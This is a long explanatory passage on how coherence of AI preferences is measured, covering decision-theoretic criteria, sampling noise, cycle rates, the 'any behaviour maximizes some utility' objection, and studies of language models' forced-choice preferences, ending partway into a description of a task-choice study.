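# Measuring Coherence in AI Systems: What Each Measure Captures and When Models Can Be Compared

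## Preferences, choices and what a coherence score is

Measuring coherence in an AI system means checking whether many of its answers fit together, not whether each one is right. The systems studied are mostly language models, and researchers disagree about whether more capable models do better on such checks. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes and reported that more capable models had more orderly preferences. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) had models attempt the same problems many times and reported that, in several settings, variation between runs accounted for a larger share of the error in bigger models. Both findings can be true because "coherence" refers to how orderly a model's preferences are in the first paper and to how much its errors vary between runs in the second.

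A coherence criterion is a condition that a system's choices or answers must meet as a set, such as containing no preference cycles (X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X). A coherence score is a number that measures how closely a set of answers meets one such criterion. A good score on one criterion does not guarantee a good score on another, so it helps to name the criterion each time.

### Preference relations and utility functions

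Most of the criteria come from decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs, values and choices ought to fit together. Its basic notion is weak preference. An agent weakly prefers X to Y, written X ≽ Y, if it regards X as at least as good as Y. If X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not, the agent strictly prefers X. If both hold, the agent is indifferent and values the two equally. If neither holds, the agent has a preferential gap, which means it neither prefers one option to the other nor values them equally.

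Completeness requires that for every pair of options X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. Transitivity requires that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Philosophers dispute whether a rational chooser has to meet either condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty, where it is far from obvious that everyone must have a ranking.

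A utility function assigns numbers to options so that a preferred option gets a higher number and options of equal value get the same number. When the set of options is finite, a chooser has a utility function exactly when their preferences are complete and transitive. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Assigning 0 to Amsterdam, 1 to Bangkok and 2 to Cardiff represents this ranking, and so does assigning 0, 1 and 100, because only the order matters. If the traveller also preferred Amsterdam to Cardiff, no assignment would work, because Amsterdam's number would have to be below Bangkok's, Bangkok's below Cardiff's and Cardiff's below Amsterdam's. Numbers also cannot represent a preferential gap, where the chooser neither prefers one option nor values the two equally, because any two numbers are either equal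 or unequal.

An order alone does not tell us how much better Cardiff is than Bangkok. To get at that, Frank Ramsey and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern brought in lotteries, options that yield each of several outcomes with a given probability. Offer the traveller a ticket that pays out Cardiff with probability *p* and Amsterdam otherwise, and raise *p* until the ticket seems exactly as good as a sure trip to Bangkok. Say this happens at *p* = 3/4. Put Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. The expected utility of the ticket is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability:

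EU = 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4

So Bangkok is at 3/4. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a chooser's preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive and meet some further conditions, the chooser acts as if maximizing expected utility.

The zero and the unit of this scale remain arbitrary. If we set Amsterdam to 1 and Cardiff to 5, Bangkok becomes 4, but the traveller's preferences stay the same. We therefore can't tell from two models' utility numbers alone whether one values an outcome more than the other does. A comparison between models has to use the pattern of choices, such as how often it contains a cycle.

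### Why a model has choice probabilities

The traveller either prefers Cardiff or does not, but a language model's preference is less definite because its output involves chance. At each step, the model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software then makes what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice among the tokens. A token with score *z* gets a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where the temperature setting *T* controls how strongly the choice favours the highest-scoring token.

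With two possible answers, this amounts to raising the odds to the power 1/*T*. Suppose a model at temperature 1 answers "A" 60% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 2. It would answer "A" 55% of the time at temperature 2, 69% at temperature 0.5 and, in theory, 100% at temperature 0. Changing the temperature therefore changes the model's decisiveness, meaning how far its choice probabilities are from 50/50, even though the model itself stays the same.

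A study at temperature 0 gets one answer per question, so it cannot distinguish a 51/49 split from a 99/1 split. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026), a study of how answer formats affect measured preferences, used deterministic output. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) ran all its models at temperature 1 on choices between tasks. Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question in most of their experiments. Raw figures from these three studies are not on the same scale.

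Even at temperature 0, a model can give different answers to the same question. Computers round as they add, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) attribute changes in that order to whatever else is running on the same chip. In the four models they tested, token probabilities shifted significantly when they were between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less when they were near 0 or 1. Thinking Machines Lab, in an analysis quoted by Willison (2025), instead attributes most of the variation to server load, which changes how many requests the machine processes together. Under either explanation, an answer is most likely to change when the model's top options are almost equally probable, which happens often in preference studies.

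Experimenters can control some of this. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that uses a fixed random seed for each request. This makes runs repeatable even above temperature 0, but slows them by about 34% on average. It is little help to someone who uses a company's model over the internet. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let the user set the temperature at all.

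The usual remedy is to ask the question repeatedly and take the share of "A" answers. With *n* runs and a true probability *p*, that share has a standard error of √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). For *p* = 60% and 30 runs, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so 30 runs will often fail to distinguish a 60/40 preference from a 50/50 one. Pooling hundreds of pairs gives a steadier score, but noise can still bias it, because random flips can create cycles where the underlying preferences have none.

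Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can often turn this on or off or limit its length. With reasoning off and one-letter answers, an experimenter who has access to the token probabilities can read the choice probability from a single run. With reasoning on, much of the randomness comes from which chain the model writes, and the answer may be nearly settled by the time the model reaches the letter. The choice probability is then an average over all the chains the model might have written, which experimenters estimate in practice by running the model many times. When comparing models, it is safest to treat the same model with reasoning on and with reasoning off as two systems.

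### Stated and revealed preference

Economists can find out what someone prefers by asking, which gives a stated preference, or by watching what the person chooses, which gives a revealed preference. The two often differ in people. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), most economists did not go that far.

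Reports are harder to distinguish from behaviour in a program that mostly produces text. A person's reply to a survey question can be treated as a report on their own mind or as verbal behaviour. For language models the second reading is safer, because it does not assume that there is a mental state to report. "The model prefers X" then means that it picks X, with some probability, under specified conditions. Wang and colleagues adopt this reading and say that it lets them avoid the question of whether AI systems are conscious.

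On the behavioural reading, preference is nothing more than choice, so completeness holds automatically whenever the format demands a choice. A forced-choice question makes the model pick one of two options, with no way to abstain or call them equal. It cannot by itself reveal a preferential gap, because the model has to answer "A" or "B" even if neither answer reflects an underlying preference.

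Mazeika and colleagues relied mainly on stated preferences, describing two states of the world and asking the model which one it would prefer. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared answers to general prompts with decisions in concrete scenarios, and called the decisions revealed preferences. In one case, the general question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and the concrete scenario put the model in control of a trolley. Wang and colleagues object that the trolley is still hypothetical, because the model had no reason to think it faced a real choice. In their own experiments, the model picks one of two tasks and then has to carry it out.

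That is closer to what economists mean, though perhaps not the same thing. A shopper who buys one item gives up money that could have been spent on another. It is unclear whether a model gives up anything by doing one task rather than another, and such experiments are partly meant to find out. The objection also applies more to the label "revealed" than to the measurements, since hypothetical choices can contain cycles just as real ones can. But researchers use the label in different ways. Mahajan and colleagues, for instance, use it for choices in written dilemmas, as do Gu, Wang and Han.

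### Putting capability on an axis

To show that more capable models score higher, we also need a measure of capability. The simplest is the parameter count, the number of adjustable weights in a model. It works fairly well within one family. Hägele and colleagues used it for the Qwen3 models, which share an architecture and have up to 32 billion parameters, but even there they called size an "imperfect proxy for intelligence". It works poorly across families, because a newer small model can outperform an older large one, and the developers of the leading commercial models mostly don't publish parameter counts.

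A benchmark score avoids the problem of secrecy because any model can take the test. Mazeika and colleagues plotted their results against accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of more than 15,000 questions in 57 subjects. Wang and colleagues rejected MMLU because many of their 20 models had saturated it. When scores cluster near the maximum, a one-point gap may reflect a large difference in ability or none. The format may also distort the comparison, since both MMLU and a forced choice between two outcomes ask for a letter. A weak model that confuses the labels will do badly on both, and this alone would make preferences appear more coherent as capability rises. Experiments that separate label confusion from incoherent preferences could show how much of the reported trend this explains.

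Composite indices combine many tests, so they still separate the strongest models when a single exam no longer does. Wang and colleagues used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which their models scored from 12 to 57. However, someone has to choose the tests and their weights, and different choices can change how the models rank. Coverage is also incomplete. Mahajan and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index and found scores for only 16 of their 24 models, and the eight without scores are probably not a random sample.

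None of these numbers properly accounts for reasoning. Hägele and colleagues found that a larger reasoning budget improves performance, so one model can have several capability scores. A study that lists a model only once should measure its capability and coherence at the same reasoning setting.

### From a question to a score

Operationalizing a question means turning it into a procedure that produces a number. For a coherence score, this means fixing the options, the questions, the scoring rule and the baseline (the score a chooser with no preferences would get) before looking at the answers. Afterwards, it is too easy to pick whichever version gives tidier results.

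The same behaviour can give very different cycle rates under different scoring rules. In the three-holiday example, suppose a model picks Cardiff over Bangkok 60% of the time, Bangkok over Amsterdam 60% of the time, and Amsterdam over Cardiff 60% of the time. If the rule takes the majority answer for each pair, the preferences form a cycle, so the cycle rate is 100%. If the rule draws one answer for each pair, the chance of a cycle in either direction is 0.6³ + 0.4³, or 28%. If the rule records a preference only where the model is at least 80% consistent, it records none here, so the cycle rate is 0%. The 28% is close to the baseline of 25%, which is the rate for a chooser that tosses a fair coin for every pair.

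A coherence score also depends on the options. The same chooser will tend to produce few cycles when the options are far apart in value and many when they are nearly equal. Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes range from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and a chooser with any preferences at all should find it easy to choose between those two. Choosing between two similar kayaks would be harder.

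Mahajan and colleagues tested the effect of question format directly. They ranked 16 values by each model's stated preferences and again by its choices in dilemmas, then measured how well the two rankings matched. When both sets of questions forced a choice, the match had no clear relation to capability. When models could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the stated-preference questions, the match rose with capability, with a rank correlation of 0.58 across 16 models. When they could give those answers in the dilemmas too, the relation disappeared. Had the team used only one format, whether it reported a trend would have depended on which answers it allowed. The positive correlation needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because it comes from few models and appeared in only one of the three formats.

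## The objection that any behaviour maximizes some utility function

A coherence score is informative only if a system could have scored badly. According to a well-known objection, no system can fail the most famous criterion, having a utility function, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. If that is right, it makes no sense to ask whether more capable models come closer to having one.

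The objection began as a reply to an argument about advanced AI. Arbital's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* presents the argument using pizza toppings as an example. Someone who prefers mushroom to pineapple, pineapple to onion and onion to mushroom may pay for swap after swap and end up with the topping they started with. Ranking the three toppings in any order would prevent this. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes how people extend the point to AI. They argue that a very capable agent would correct any such failures we could notice, so we should model it as maximizing expected utility. Many people think such agents are dangerous.

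*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, reduces his objection to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Any behaviour whatsoever maximizes some utility function.
2. Not all behaviour is goal-directed.
3. So the fact that a system's behaviour maximizes some utility function does not imply that the behaviour is goal-directed.

"Goal-directed" here means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, which is roughly how *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) uses the term. Few people would dispute premise 2, since a rock does not behave this way. The objection rests mainly on premise 1, which matters for measurement even if we set goals aside. If it is true, every model has a utility function, and no study could find that capable models are more likely to have one.

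### How to build the function

Call the complete record of what a system observes and does, from start to finish, a history. Let *h*\* be the history that in fact occurred, and define

U(*h*) = 1 if *h* = *h*\*, and U(*h*) = 0 otherwise.

The system's own history scores 1 and no history scores higher, so the system has maximized U. A rock that lies on a hillside for a thousand years likewise maximizes the function that assigns 1 to exactly that history. Behaviour that looks self-defeating also maximizes such a function. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a chooser with cyclic preferences who can pay a penny for each of three swaps and end up with the original option, three pence poorer. If the chooser does this, U assigns 1 to that history too.

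Shah's version also covers what the system would have done in situations that never arose. It starts from the system's policy, the rule that gives its action after any history. The utility function assigns 1 to each action the policy prescribes and 0 to any other action, so the policy scores 1 at every step and any other policy scores less.

A utility function that gives one point for each step matching the policy needs a small change if a system can affect how long it runs. Suppose a program's policy is to idle at every step except the third, when it switches itself off. It scores 3. A program that idles at the third step too, and keeps idling until step 10, scores 9. If the function gives no points from the first departure onward, the second program scores only 2, and the original policy is optimal again.

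The objection needs a different utility function for language models because their output involves chance. An agent that maximizes expected utility can randomize between two answers only if they have the same expected utility. At temperature 1, the softmax function gives every token some probability, so a model's policy is optimal only under utility functions that make all its possible answers equally good. The simplest of these assigns the same utility to every history. No answer could be a mistake under that function, so we learn nothing about a model from the fact that it maximizes it.

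A chooser can break the axioms of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, but Shah argues that they do not rule out such tricks in a world without chance, because most of them concern lotteries. Independence, for example, as EJT states it in *There are no coherence theorems*, requires anyone who strictly prefers X to Y to also prefer a gamble on X to the same gamble with Y in X's place. (EJT also argues that the theorems usually cited do not show that agents without a utility function must act self-defeatingly.) Without chance, the axioms require only transitive preferences over outcomes. An observer who sees the system bring about one history instead of the others can meet that requirement by ranking that history first.

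Most of the replies accept the construction but dispute its importance. The *Comment* calls the argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and goal-directed behaviour. The 2019 blog post *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* concludes that Shah is broadly correct but that the issue is more complex than he suggests. Its author later lost confidence in two of the post's definitions but still stood by its overall argument.

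Grace disagrees more sharply. She holds that what counts is the preferences and beliefs an agent actually has, not whether an observer can describe its behaviour as maximizing something. This seems right about people, who can tell us that they never wanted to go in circles, but it is harder to apply to language models. On the behavioural reading of preference, a model's preferences are its choices, so we have nothing further to check the fitted function against. Researchers may one day be able to read preferences from a model's internal workings. Until then, we need another basis for limiting which functions count.

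One possible source is training. Developers often reward models for results, such as code that runs, and a model that went in circles would tend to get less reward, so a function like U is a poor guess about what training produces. But this is an empirical premise about how developers train models, and it needs evidence that the mathematics of utility functions doesn't provide.

### Cheap representations

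Philosophers have a more general version of the objection. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, a study of language models' preferences, cite Isaacs (2014), in *Duty and knowledge*, for the point that such representations are easy to construct. As they put it, one can always fit a utility function to a set of pairwise choices, but a good fit is not the same as reliable prediction. It is safer to treat this as an argument than as anyone's considered position, because even Isaacs does not endorse the 2014 paper, according to a footnote in *Duty And Doubt*, a paper on decision theory for duty-based ethics.

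In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) make a related argument. They claim that representation theorems, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, cannot establish what someone's degrees of belief and utilities are or justify the rule that people should maximize expected utility.

The claim that one can always fit a utility function to pairwise choices is false if taken literally. The traveller's choices among Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam form a cycle, so no set of numbers can give each chosen city a higher value than the rejected one. The claim becomes true if ties count as a fit. A model that allows for noise will also return utilities for any data, though they may fit poorly. The remaining way to make the claim true is to change what the options are, and this is the hardest to police.

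### Telling options apart

Suppose we treat "Cardiff when Bangkok was on offer" and "Cardiff when Amsterdam was on offer" as different options, and do the same for the other cities. The traveller's three choices now involve six options, each of which appears once. If we assign a utility of 1 to the three options the traveller picked and 0 to the other three, the cycle disappears.

This works for any number of options. Ten cities make 45 pairs, and describing each city by the pair it appears in turns the ten cities into 90 options. No option appears in two questions, so no set of answers can conflict. This is the history construction on a smaller scale, with the menu (the set of options on offer) in place of the whole history. A further question could not reveal a conflict either, because no two-city menu can offer both Cardiff-when-Bangkok-was-on-offer and Cardiff-when-Amsterdam-was-on-offer.

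Redescribing outcomes can also remove a violation of the independence axiom. Someone might prefer Cardiff to Bangkok, yet prefer a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam to one between Cardiff and Amsterdam. These preferences violate the axiom if Cardiff is the same outcome in both cases, but not if "Cardiff for certain" and "Cardiff by luck" count as different outcomes.

We can't simply ban redescription, because every decision problem involves some view of which differences matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. Without it, you are wet if it rains, and free and dry if it doesn't. With it, you are "encumbered, dry" in either case. The four combinations of choice and weather give only three outcomes, because the example treats staying dry under an umbrella in the rain as the same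 outcome as carrying it under a clear sky. Someone who loves the sound of rain on an umbrella would need to count these as different outcomes.

### Broome's limit on redescription

The philosopher John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), answered that we must use standards of rationality to limit how finely we tell options apart. He proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

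His example is a man called Maurice, who prefers Rome to a mountaineering trip because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But between home and the mountains, he chooses the mountains, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences appear to form a cycle, but they don't if it is rational to care about cowardice, because staying at home to avoid the mountains is then a different outcome from staying at home to avoid Rome.

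The rule works well in easy cases. It is not rational to prefer Cardiff listed first to Cardiff listed second. So if a model reverses its choice when an experimenter swaps the order, we can't excuse the reversal by treating "Cardiff, listed first" as a separate option. The traveller with the three cities would also need a reason, and merely having Bangkok on offer doesn't provide one.

Other cases are harder because the menu itself can give the model information. A choice between a kayak and a fall in global poverty looks like a test of ethics, unlike a choice between a kayak and a canoe. Under Broome's rule, a kayak chosen during an ethics test is a different outcome only if it is rational for a model's preferences to depend on the test, and decision theory does not determine whether that is rational.

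The proposal's main drawback is that it presupposes an account of which preferences are rational, so people with different accounts will find different numbers of cycles in the same answers. Followers of David Hume tend to think that no preference is irrational in itself, and anyone who thinks this can't use the rule to exclude anything. A generous enough researcher could also find a reason behind any cycle.

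Measurement requires less than Broome wanted. Experimenters can decide which differences between options count before they see any answers, publish that decision, and report the result relative to it, for example that a model's choices contain cycles when the options are described as cities. Such a result does not by itself settle whether the model is irrational. Critics may think the description is too coarse, but nobody can adjust it afterwards to explain away the cycles.

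Language models make this somewhat easier. A person who considers Cardiff on Monday and again on Friday brings different memories to the two choices, and a defender could use those memories to explain why the choices differ. An experimenter can ask a model every question in a fresh conversation, so that only the menu changes.

### What makes a test informative

A test must meet four conditions to avoid the objection. The experimenter has to fix the options in advance. The class of permitted utility functions has to be narrow enough that some possible answers would fit none of them. The experimenter has to know what score random choices would get. And the fitted function has to predict choices it was not fitted to.

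Even when the options are fixed, a function that gives every option the same number fits any set of choices if ties count as a fit. Requiring the chosen option to have a higher number rules out that function, along with nearly all possible sets of answers. Ten options form 45 pairs, which can be answered in about 35 trillion ways, but only 3.6 million of those fit a strict ranking. A chooser who tossed a coin for each pair would fit a ranking about once in 10 million attempts.

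Researchers can also restrict what utility may depend on. *A simple toy coherence theorem*, an online post, assigns value only to final states. For example, a robot might be able to reach both the kitchen and the garage from either the hall or the porch. If it stops in the kitchen when it starts in the hall, but in the garage when it starts on the porch, no strict ranking of the two rooms fits both runs. If a policy's choices between final states contain no such conflicts, the post sorts those states into an order and uses each state's position as its value. The policy is then optimal for those values.

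Restricting the class of utility functions can exclude too much. Suppose an AI assistant picks one result over another unless getting it would require a lie. Its choices depend on the path as well as the final state, so a test based only on final states could count them as inconsistent. Researchers who narrow the class should therefore explain why the excluded functions don't matter for their question.

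The score for random choice matters because a function fitted after the fact will seem to fit almost any set of choices well. If coin flips decide all three pairwise choices among three cities, the choices form a ranking three times in four, and otherwise the best ranking still matches two of the three. On average, the best ranking matches 92% of the coin's choices. With ten options, the chance that any ranking matches at least 42 of the coin's 45 choices is less than 1 in 500.

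The chance score is not always obvious. When Ajayi and colleagues tested predictions on held-out choices, the predictions scored 91.8% with the real labels and 66.4% with shuffled labels, on a measure where blind guessing normally scores 50%. Simple rules also need to be ruled out, along with random choice, because they can pass economists' tests of rationality.

### Ten choices and an eleventh

To see why prediction matters, take a chooser that tosses a fair coin for every question. An experimenter numbers eleven cities and asks about neighbours only: 1 or 2, 2 or 3, and so on up to 10 or 11. Suppose the coin picks 2, 3, 3, 5, 5, 6, 8, 9, 9 and 11. The following utilities fit all ten choices:

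| City | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The eleventh question is city 1 or city 11. The function gives city 11 the higher utility, so it predicts city 11. That prediction will be right half the time, because the coin flip is independent of the other answers. Subtracting 3 from the utilities of cities 7 to 11 gives another function that fits the ten choices equally well but predicts city 1.

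The experimenter fixed the cities in advance and excluded ties, but the perfect fit is still no evidence of coherence, because the ten questions form a chain and answers to a chain can't conflict. Even after the eleventh question closes the loop, the answers form a cycle only if all eleven run the same way round. Answers chosen by coin flip would do that once in 1,024 attempts on average.

We can do much better with ten questions. Five cities make ten pairs, and only 120 of the 1,024 possible sets of answers fit a strict ranking, so this design would detect a coin about 88% of the time. We can also hold out one pair, fit a ranking to the other nine, and predict the missing answer. For a chooser with a real ranking, the nine answers settle the tenth unless the two cities are next to each other in the ranking, as they are in four of the ten pairs. If we guess in those cases, we will be right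 80% of the time on average over all ten pairs, compared with 50% for the coin.

Eighty per cent is therefore the best result to expect, even from a perfectly consistent chooser. Held-out pairs of cities already in the ranking also test only whether that ranking is stable. The ranking doesn't cover a twelfth city, so predicting choices that involve one would require a rule about what makes one city better than another.

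The objection succeeds against the bare claim that a system has a utility function, because the same is true of the coin and the rock. It is much weaker against a result such as that of Mazeika and colleagues, who asked their models about a fixed list of outcomes. Being able to compute utilities from the answers shows little by itself. But the models' preferences could have formed cycles as often as a coin's would, and the cycle rate measures how far they avoided this.

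## Transitivity and completeness rates in forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues reported that the cycle rate, the probability that choices among three randomly drawn options form a cycle, fell below 1% in the largest models they tested. They also found that larger models split their answers less evenly and that utility functions predicted their choices better. A model that answers more consistently can improve on all three measures even if its ranking of the options stays the same, so these results are not necessarily three separate signs of more orderly preferences.

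### From outcomes to utilities

The team compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". In each question, they showed a model two of these descriptions, asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". They tested 18 open-weight models and 5 proprietary ones. All of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2023 and 2024, so the results come from an earlier generation of systems.

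A model's choice can depend on which option comes first, so the team asked about each pair ten times in each order, at temperature 1. If a model picks the parrot 9 times out of 10 when it comes first and 7 out of 10 when it comes second, the estimated probability of choosing the parrot is 16/20, or 80%.

With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about 20 times each. In the version presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Mazeika and colleagues report fitting the utilities to 8,965 pairs, about 7% of the total. They started with a random selection, fitted a first set of utilities, and then added pairs in batches. They favoured pairs whose utilities looked similar and whose outcomes had appeared in few questions so far, because answers about closely matched outcomes reveal more about the ranking than answers to easy questions.

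To turn the answers into utilities, they used a random utility model, in which each option's value is drawn afresh with noise at each choice and the higher draw wins. In the Thurstonian version, the value of option *x* follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

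where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below *t*. Suppose the parrot has a mean of 1, a coffee mug has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The denominator is 1, so the model picks the parrot with probability Φ(1), or 84%. If both variances were 2, the denominator would be 2 and the probability would drop to Φ(0.5), or 69%. Fitting the model means finding the 500 means and 500 variances that best reproduce the observed choice probabilities.

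The formula predicts that a model will choose the option with the higher mean more than half the time, whatever the variances. The predicted majority choices therefore always form a ranking, so the fitted utilities will mispredict some choices if the model's real majority choices form a cycle. This is why the team could use accuracy on randomly drawn held-out pairs to test whether a model's preferences have an order.

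### Cycles, decisiveness and fit

The cycle rate fell sharply as accuracy on the MMLU exam rose. Fit accuracy, the share of held-out pairs for which the utilities predict the model's more common choice, rose with MMLU accuracy (correlation 0.76). Decisiveness also rose, as measured by average confidence, the share of answers that went to the more popular option in each pair.

The paper calls decisiveness "one proxy" for completeness, but it is a loose one because completeness allows indifference. A chooser who valued all 500 outcomes equally would have complete preferences but the lowest possible decisiveness. The paper also notes that a rise in decisiveness does not show whether the preferences are orderly or "merely random arrangements".

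The conference version adds a comparison with a simulated chooser that answers "A" or "B" at random. The random chooser's fit accuracy was 50.3%, compared with 92.0% for GPT-4o, and its average confidence was 58.7%, compared with 90.3%. Its confidence is above 50% because 20 coin tosses seldom split evenly, and the more common side gets 58.8% of them on average. With two tosses per pair, the more common side would average 75%, so average confidence is comparable between studies only if they ask each question the same number of times.

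### Deriving the cycle rate

Write p(*xy*) for the probability that a chooser picks *x* over *y*. If the answers are independent, the probability of a cycle among three options is

p(*xy*) p(*yz*) p(*zx*) + p(*yx*) p(*zy*) p(*xz*)

The two terms cover the two directions the circle can run. If a chooser tosses a coin for every choice, each term is 1/8, and the two add up to the 25% baseline.

Now take a chooser that ranks *x* above *y* above *z* and follows this ranking with probability *q* on each pair. Then p(*xy*), p(*yz*) and p(*xz*) all equal *q*, and the reverse choices each have probability 1 − *q*. The cycle rate is

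*q*²(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)²*q* = *q*(1 − *q*)

At *q* = 0.9 this comes to 9%. The chooser's ranking is transitive and never changes, so every one of these cycles comes from noise. The figure falls below 1% only when *q* is about 0.99 or higher.

The cycle rate therefore mixes disorder (having no consistent ranking) with indecision (having one but not always following it). The table compares five choosers.

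| Chooser | Average decisiveness | Cycle rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin for every answer | 50% | 25% |
| Follows a ranking 90% of the time | 90% | 9% |
| Follows a ranking 99% of the time | 99% | 1% |
| Follows a ranking 80% of the time for neighbours and 95% for the outer pair | 85% | 7% |
| Tosses a coin once per pair, then always repeats that answer | 100% | 25% |

The last chooser is completely decisive but has no ranking, so high decisiveness does not guarantee a low cycle rate. A low cycle rate in a decisive model is therefore good evidence that its preferences have an order. The trend across models is harder to interpret. If a weak model and a strong one had the same ranking but the strong one followed it more reliably, the strong one would be more decisive and have fewer cycles. The fall in cycles and the rise in decisiveness that Mazeika and colleagues report are therefore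 not two independent findings.

For a chooser with a ranking, the cycle rate also depends on where the indecision falls, not just on how much of it there is. The fourth chooser in the table hesitates mostly between options next to each other in the ranking, as the Thurstonian model predicts when the variances are equal. Someone who followed the ranking 85% of the time on every pair would have a cycle rate of about 13%, nearly twice the fourth chooser's.

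Temperature can also change the cycle rate, even when it barely affects the ranking. Mazeika and colleagues varied the temperature for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and found that the fitted means hardly changed, with correlations above 0.99. But lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds of a one-letter answer, so a model that follows its ranking 90% of the time would follow it 98.8% of the time, and its cycle rate would fall from 9% to 1.2%.

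Fit accuracy is less sensitive to indecision because it uses the majority of 20 answers per pair. If a model follows a ranking 75% of the time, the majority contradicts the ranking in fewer than 2% of pairs. At 60%, the majority contradicts it in 13% of pairs and ties in another 12%, so even someone who knew the true ranking could predict only about 86% of the untied pairs. GPT-4o's 92% is therefore strong evidence that it has a ranking. Weak models' low scores could reflect either disordered preferences or many choices close to 50/50.

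One way to separate disorder from indecision is to subtract the cycle rate implied by the fitted utilities from the observed rate. For example, if the fitted utilities imply 9% and the observed rate is also 9%, indecision explains all the cycles, but if the observed rate is 15%, something else must account for the remaining 6 points. Comparing this excess across models would be more informative than comparing raw rates.

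The exact cycle rates also need some caution. The conference version gives the logarithm of the cycle probability as −0.484 for the random chooser and −1.61 for GPT-4o. In base 10 these correspond to 33% and 2.5%, so GPT-4o would not be among the models below 1%. The formula gives 25% for the random chooser, so the team's calculation seems to differ from it in some detail. GPT-4o's rate is still far below the random chooser's under either figure.

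### Do the utilities extend to lotteries?

Fitted utilities are more convincing if they also predict behaviour in other kinds of question. Mazeika and colleagues first tried lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0. They treated each lottery as one more option, estimated its utility from the model's choices, and compared this with the expected utility of its outcomes. If $0 has a utility of −1 and $100 has a utility of 1, the lottery's expected utility is 0, so an estimate of 0.3 would be an error of 0.3.

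The average error fell as MMLU accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.87. The trend was similar but weaker, with a correlation of −0.68, for lotteries that left the probabilities unstated. One such lottery was a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election. Its utility should be close to the average of the utilities of individual Democratic candidates winning, weighted by their chances.

This test is stricter than the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Under the axioms, the distances between utilities come from choices between lotteries, while Thurstonian distances come from how reliably a chooser picks one option over another, so the two scales can differ. For example, always picking $100 over $99 and over nothing is consistent with the axioms, but both choices are equally reliable, so their reliability can't show that one gap is larger than the other. An expected utility maximizer could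 therefore do badly on the test, which makes the small errors of the stronger models more interesting. But some of the trend may again come from noise, because erratic answers make the estimated utility of a lottery less accurate.

The team also built 20 scenarios in which one state of affairs can lead to another. In one, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he doesn't. If a model values hard work as a means to promotion, its utilities for working hard and not working hard should reflect these chances. Models with higher MMLU scores had smaller errors (a correlation of −0.56 between score and error). When the team used unrealistic chances, with hard work making promotion less likely, the errors were much larger and the trend disappeared. The models' utilities seem to reflect how the world usually works more than the numbers in the question.

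In another test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is the paper's most direct link between the forced choices and other behaviour, though the models still only had to name an option.

### Choosing tasks and then doing them

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published a test of the same trends on 20 newer models from ten providers. Each model had to start on the task it chose. For one experiment, they used 180 questions from Quora, 20 in each of nine categories, such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. They added 20 synthetic "leisure" questions, designed to elicit the kind of text that models write when they are free to write about anything.

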